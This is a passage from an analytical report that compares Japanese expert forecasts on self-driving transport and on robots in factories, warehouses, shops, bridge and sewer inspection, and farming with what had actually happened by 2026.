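| Regional transport and logistics sustained by self-driving vehicles and drones by 2031 | Partly realized | Partly realized |
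| Government target: driverless services in limited areas by 2020 | Met, just | Missed |

The government's target shows that a service can meet the easier standard with only partial automation. In December 2020, the carts in Eiheiji began carrying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, while one person watched three of them from a control room and could take over. This was the driverless service in a limited area that the government had promised, but it was Level 2 because a human was still responsible for watching the road.

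The wording of the city topic supports the easier standard, because it describes a passenger service in urban areas without saying that the service has to be common. Matsuyama's bus meets that standard. But most of the experts who forecast 2029 were surely thinking of something more useful than an 800-metre bus route, so "partly realized" is a fairer description of what a resident of a Japanese city can use.

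The regional topic covers self-driving vehicles and drones that keep regional public transport going and transform logistics, together with the technology to manage them. According to NISTEP's *第11回科学技術予測調査 デルファイ調査結果速報 ＜ICT・アナリティクス・サービス分野＞* (2019), 71 experts expected this technology in 2027 and its use in Japan in 2031. This topic is harder to satisfy with a single example, because one bus route, even if it works, can't sustain a region's transport.

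The government's 2026 plans show that widespread use was still years away. In April the transport ministry set out stages for reaching it, and in June the Digital Agency published a proposal for 10,000 service vehicles by fiscal 2030. That fiscal year ends in March 2031, so the deadline is close to the date the experts forecast for the regional topic.

Japan has roughly 60,000 route buses and 200,000 taxis, so if the 10,000 vehicles were all buses or taxis, they would make up about 4% of the combined fleet. That would be enough to make driverless services familiar in many towns, though most passengers would still travel with a driver. Reaching 10,000 would require growth far beyond that of the first two years of legal Level 4 services.

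### Why services spread slowly

Regulation was clearly necessary, as the experts had predicted, but it can't explain why so few services ran once the law allowed them. NISTEP's earlier assessments had found that transport topics often failed because of cost as well as technology, and self-driving vehicles had both problems.

Unusual situations on the road are the main technical difficulty. A system that handles thousands of bicycles with riders can still fail on a bicycle without one. In the tenth round, respondents listed the technologies that supervised driving would need, including better recognition of the surroundings, judgement of what is happening, and ways to prove that complex software has no defects. That list has proved mostly accurate. Running carts and buses on old railway lines largely avoids unusual situations, because it removes most of the cars, junctions and parked vans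 that cause them. Success on such a route is therefore weak evidence that the same vehicle could cope with a busy street.

The respondents were also right about equipment costs. They asked for much cheaper sensors, especially the laser scanners that many self-driving vehicles use to measure distances. Small towns cannot easily afford a vehicle full of such equipment. In fiscal 2024 the transport ministry subsidized about a hundred local self-driving projects, far more than the number of sites with Level 4 permission. Money was evidently available for trials, which don't have to cover their costs.

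Whether a permanent service can do so depends mainly on staff. If one person supervises *n* vehicles from a control room and each vehicle also carries *a* attendants, then:

staff per vehicle = a + 1/n

An ordinary bus needs one driver. Eiheiji's original plan, with one supervisor for every three vehicles and no staff on board, needs only 0.33 workers per vehicle. If the operator keeps a safety attendant on each vehicle, the number rises to 1.33, so automation adds to the wage bill until operators trust the system enough to remove the attendant.

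Respondents in the tenth round didn't foresee this problem. They asked for ways to monitor the driver's condition, which made sense because their topic still involved a driver. Five years later, the wording of the Level 4 topic still included one. The experts on the regional topic came closer to identifying the real difficulty. For social realization, 75% of them chose regulation, but 72% also chose a better business environment and 61% cooperation within Japan, the highest share for cooperation of any topic in the computing and services field.

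Liability seems less important than people often assume. In 2018 a transport ministry study group recommended keeping the existing compensation rule, under which the vehicle's owner or operator is liable first and the insurer can then claim from the manufacturer, so victims don't have to prove that software was at fault. Criminal responsibility after a fatal accident is less settled and may make manufacturers and operators more cautious than the compensation rules alone would.

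Security could still delay larger fleets. In 2019 experts forecast that technology to make intrusion into the control systems of cars and critical infrastructure practically impossible would exist in 2028 and be in use in Japan in 2029. They rated it the second most important of the 107 topics in computing and services. A town with three slow carts can manage without such protection for a while, but an operator with thousands of vehicles on public roads would take a much greater risk.

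## Robots in factories, warehouses, farms and infrastructure inspection

Unlike a bus operator, a factory owner can rebuild the site to suit the machines. In 1981 the robot maker Fanuc opened a plant near Mount Fuji where machine tools cut parts overnight with almost nobody on the floor, though people still assembled the parts by day. Since 2001, robots on some Fanuc lines have built other robots for up to a month at a time without supervision.

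Several of the survey topics describe sites that operate without workers, and few companies have gone that far. Such a site is much harder to build than a robot that does one job.

### From machining to unmanned shops

The fifth round, which experts answered in 1991, had 72 topics on production and 74 on farming, forestry and fisheries, according to NISTEP's *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey* (1992). One topic in the fifth and sixth rounds described AI that plans how to machine a part and a machine that then cuts it directly from the design data. Experts gave the topic importance scores of 67 and 66 out of 100, but Kishimoto and Tomizawa's list has no date for it.

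To machine a part, a programmer normally studies the design, chooses the tools and the order of the cuts, decides how to hold the part, and prepares instructions for the machine. Software has long helped prepare the instructions. Arum, a company in Kanazawa, now sells AI software that also makes many of the earlier choices and produces a machining program from a 3D design. The software doesn't cover every kind of part, and workshops still need people to set up the machines, so the topic is partly realized.

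Manufacturing still had its own chapter in NISTEP's eighth-round report (2005). For the tenth round, NISTEP put some manufacturing topics in a new field on services. In its tenth-round report, NISTEP cited as one reason Industry 4.0, a German programme to connect machines, factories and suppliers through shared data. By the eleventh round, unmanned factories shared a single topic with shops, warehouses and home delivery.

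The table gives the dated topics, with horizons counted from the questionnaires in 1991 and 2019. It has no dates from the twelfth round.

| Survey round | Topic, shortened | Technical / social | Horizon (years) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | Micromachines do assembly, chipmaking and other fine work | 2004 (practical use) | 13 | Partly realized |
| Eleventh | Robots replace people in costly or dangerous inspections of buildings and infrastructure | 2025 / 2027 | 6 / 8 | Realized early (technical); not yet due (social) |
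| Eleventh | Unmanned farming with self-driving tractors, precision agriculture and control systems that use its data | 2026 / 2027 | 7 / 8 | Realized early (technical); not yet due (social) |
| Eleventh | Widespread robots make factories, shops, warehouses and home delivery unmanned | 2026 / 2029 | 7 / 10 | Partly realized (technical); not yet due (social) |
| Eleventh | AI, connected devices and robots transform farm productivity and end labour shortages | 2029 / 2031 | 10 / 12 | Not yet due |
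| Eleventh | Most people order customized goods instead of buying them ready-made | 2029 / 2031 | 10 / 12 | Not yet due |
| Eleventh | Physical shops take 10% or less of consumer spending | 2030 / 2032 | 11 / 13 | Not yet due |
| Eleventh | AI automates most work and about 30% of working-age people don't work | 2032 / 2036 | 13 / 17 | Not yet due |

Micromachines count as partly realized because chip factories and laboratories use tiny mechanical devices, mainly for sensing and testing, but full-size robots still do most automated assembly.

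The shopping forecast looks much too early. Online sales made up about 10% of Japanese consumer spending on goods in 2024, and that share would have to rise to about 90% within eight years for the forecast to come true.

In the twelfth round, an unmanned site was no longer always the goal of automation. The highest-scoring AI topics, at 86 out of 100, included one on using AI to create jobs and halve working hours, whereas the eleventh-round topic on a society where 30% don't work had scored 62. Koiwai describes a proposal in the March 2026 summary report to use AI and robots that deliberately stop short of full automation, so that people keep some room for creativity.

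### What experts thought the three nearest topics needed

Three topics from the eleventh survey have now reached their forecast dates for technical realization. The table gives NISTEP's results for them, including the main measures that experts chose for social realization.

| | Unmanned factories, shops, warehouses and delivery | Inspection robots | Unmanned farming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 156 | 191 | 176 |
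| Importance (−2 to +2) | 1.24 | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| Japan's competitiveness (−2 to +2) | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Regulation | 74% | 54% | 51% |
| Business environment | 69% | 65% | 73% |
| Business subsidies | 54% | 71% | 71% |
| Training and securing people | 52% | 66% | 57% |
| Ethical, legal and social issues | 34% | 15% | 14% |

Inspection robots ranked third for importance in the field of computing and services, and experts expected only three other topics there to come into use in Japan as early or earlier. One was unmanned farming, which they expected to be in use just a year after the technology worked. They also chose subsidies for inspection robots and unmanned farming far more often than for unmanned factories and shops, presumably because they doubted that farmers and local governments could pay.

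### How automated Japanese factories are

Japan is one of the world's main suppliers of industrial robots, but about 70% of shipments go abroad, according to the Japan Robot Association's *ロボット産業ビジョン 2050* (2025), so production figures are a poor measure of robot use in Japan's own factories. Production rose from 939 billion yen in 2021 to 1,021 billion in 2022, then fell to 892 billion in 2023 as companies in China and the West postponed investment.

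The International Federation of Robotics counted about 44,500 new industrial robots in Japan in 2024, 4% fewer than in 2023, and about 450,000 in operation. Only China installed more. World installations tripled from 178,126 in 2013 to 541,303 in 2023, just over half of them in China.

Japan had 419 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2023, behind South Korea, Singapore, China and Germany. Even in one of the most automated countries, manufacturers still employed about 24 people for every robot.

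The forecast was also about factories that are unusually hard to automate. Its Japanese wording names the *sanpin* industries, which make food, cosmetics and medicines. Fanuc's robot factory therefore wouldn't count, and neither would car plants, including those where companies have started to try out humanoids.

### Warehouses, shops and pavements

Warehouses have come closest to working without people. In 2018 the Chinese retailer JD.com showed a site near Shanghai that packed and shipped about 200,000 orders a day with four workers, who looked after the robots. That year Fast Retailing, which owns Uniqlo, said automation had cut the staff needed at its main Tokyo warehouse by 90%.

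Most automated warehouses still have far more workers than that. In mid-2025 Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth robot, at a warehouse in Japan. Many of Amazon's robots carry shelves to employees, who walk less but still have to pick out the goods.

Shops show even more clearly how much work remains after a company automates one task. Since 2020, Touch To Go, a joint venture of the railway company JR East, has run small shops where cameras track what customers pick up, so nobody has to scan the goods, but staff still restock the shelves.

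FamilyMart began automating a different task in 2022, when it started installing robots to restock drinks in 300 convenience stores. Rest of World reported in 2025 that workers in Manila each monitor about 50 of these robots and take control through a headset when one drops a can. The shops still have cashiers and cleaners. Combining the two systems would remove more jobs, but shops also have to handle deliveries, spills and customers who need help.

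Parliament regulated pavement robots much as it had Level 4 vehicles. Since April 2023, operators have been allowed to run small delivery robots on pavements at up to 6 kilometres an hour after notifying the prefecture's public safety commission. Uber Eats started robot deliveries in central Tokyo in March 2024, followed by Rakuten in the Harumi district that November. Both services cover small areas and rely on remote supervisors.

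The 74% who called for regulation were right that home delivery needed a new law. But operators have been slow to expand since the law changed, as with driverless buses. Self-driving trucks could automate the journey between warehouses, but nobody has yet connected all the stages into a supply chain without workers.

The technical forecast for 2026 has been partly realized. Unmanned delivery and nearly unmanned warehouses exist somewhere in the world, but food factories and ordinary shops still need people. The forecast date for social realization, 2029, has not yet arrived.

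### Robots that inspect bridges, tunnels and sewers

Japan built many of its roads, bridges and tunnels during the rapid growth of the 1950s to 1970s, and the number more than 50 years old is rising quickly. Since 2014 the government has required close visual inspections of about 730,000 road bridges every five years. Inspectors often need scaffolding, ropes or a vehicle with a long arm to reach the underside.

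In 2019 the transport ministry allowed inspectors to replace close visual inspection with other methods that let them judge a structure's condition equally well. A drone can photograph a bridge from below so that an inspector doesn't have to climb it, and software can mark possible cracks in the pictures. An engineer then decides which cracks matter and may still visit the bridge to tap the concrete and listen for hollow spots.

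In January 2025 a road in Yashio, north of Tokyo, collapsed above a damaged sewer pipe, and a truck fell into the hole. The pipe was too dangerous for rescuers to search, so they sent in a small drone, which in February filmed what appeared to be the truck's cab.

The topic covered only robots that replace people where inspection is expensive or dangerous, so the 2025 technical forecast has clearly been realized. Such robots were already in use before the survey. The Swiss company Flyability has sold drones in protective cages since 2016, and customers use them to inspect tanks and boilers.

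The late date may partly reflect NISTEP's method, since the median probably excluded experts who answered "already realized". The forecast date for social realization, 2027, has not yet arrived, but it looks realistic if the forecast still counts as met when engineers interpret the pictures.

### Farming without farmers in the field

Farming has a stronger reason to automate than most industries. The number of people who work mainly in farming fell by a quarter between 2020 and 2025, to about 1.02 million. A Japan Science and Technology Agency overview of farm, forestry and fishery robots lists this decline first among its reasons for using robots.

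The fifth, sixth and seventh surveys included a much more modest farm robot, operated by remote control. Its importance score fell from 62 to 61 and then 58, but its rate of postponement is unknown because there are no forecast dates. Yamaha had already begun selling remote-controlled helicopters for spraying rice in the late 1980s, and farmers now also use remote-controlled mowers on steep banks. These machines keep their operators away from chemicals and dangerous slopes.

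The eleventh-round topic was farming that needs nobody in the field, with technical realization forecast for 2026. In 2017, researchers at Harper Adams University in England sowed, tended and harvested a hectare of barley without anyone entering it. Precision agriculture and automatic climate control in greenhouses also existed before 2019. The technical forecast therefore counts as realized early, although these technologies worked separately and one hectare of barley is weak evidence that a whole farm could run this way.

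Japanese farmers are much further from that goal. An agriculture ministry guide to remotely supervised farm machines describes three levels of automation. At Level 1, satellite positioning steers the machine with a person on board. At Level 2, nobody is on board, but someone must watch from nearby. At Level 3, one person in a distant control room supervises several machines, which leave their shed, travel between fields and return by themselves.

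Kubota introduced a driverless tractor in 2017 and a driverless combine harvester in 2024, both at Level 2. According to an undated guide, Level 3 machines are not in practical use. One reason is that video has to reach the supervisor without delay, or the machine may hit someone before the supervisor can react.

Level 2 saves little labour by itself, for the reason shown by the staffing formula for buses. A tractor with one person watching it needs as many workers as a tractor with a driver. If the watcher also drives a second tractor, each machine needs half a worker. At Level 3, one person supervises *n* machines, so each needs 1/*n* of a worker. According to the agriculture ministry's *農林水産技術マップ（農業版）* (2025), developers have already achieved the two-tractor arrangement.

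The map casts doubt on the survey's date of 2027 for social realization. The ministry doesn't expect farm drones that refill themselves with seed or pesticide until 2035 or later, so until then a person will have to refill them at the field. In the map, the ministry also calls for larger fields and access roads that suit smart machines, which many of Japan's small, scattered paddies don't have. The 2027 forecast is not yet due, but it will almost certainly be missed if "unmanned" has its usual meaning.

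A twelfth-round topic on "office farming", in which workers never need to visit the field, scored 78 for importance. Office farming is close to the ministry's Level 3, so the experts evidently thought this work was still unfinished.

### Controlled settings and single buyers

Robots seem to arrive sooner where the owner controls the setting and gains from the labour saved. In a warehouse, for example, a retailer can lay out the floor for robots, keep the public away and set the saved wages against the cost of the machines.

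The Japan Robot Association's account of the market supports the point about buyers. Factories mostly buy industrial robots directly, while leasing companies and service operators buy many service robots on behalf of others. The association also blames Japan's weak position in service robots on developers who start from a technology instead of a customer's need, and on markets whose size is hard to estimate. It warns that foreign machines are taking over the Japanese market.

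The fifth-round experts didn't seem to expect care homes to be much harder for robots than factories. They forecast 2003 for practical nursing robots that could bathe people and help them use the toilet, and 2004 for micromachines in assembly. Different specialists probably gave the two dates, so the one-year gap means little. But if the experts had thought care homes much harder, the date for nursing robots should have been many years later.

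Food factories are the clearest counterexample. Each is indoors, closed to the public and run by a single employer, yet together they employ more than a million people in Japan, more than any other branch of manufacturing. Workers on a boxed-lunch line put soft, slippery and irregular pieces of food into small compartments. A robot that can grip a croquette may crush an omelette, and the menu may change several times a day.

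The fifth Delphi round already included a topic on food factories with advanced sensors and AI, which scored 56 for importance. Sensing has worked better than handling. Kewpie, a food company, uses AI to spot defective pieces of diced potato. In 2022 a plant run by the supermarket company Maxvalu Tokai began using robots to portion a single dish, potato salad, into trays. A part-time worker can switch to the next dish in seconds, so a robot has to be very cheap or very adaptable to pay for itself.

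Inspection robots can work even where the environment is not controlled. Drones can inspect dark, wet and unpredictable sewers because they only have to look. If one crashes, the operator loses a drone, whereas a delivery robot's mistake may injure a pedestrian. The variety of things a robot must handle and the consequences of its mistakes therefore matter at least as much as control over the building.
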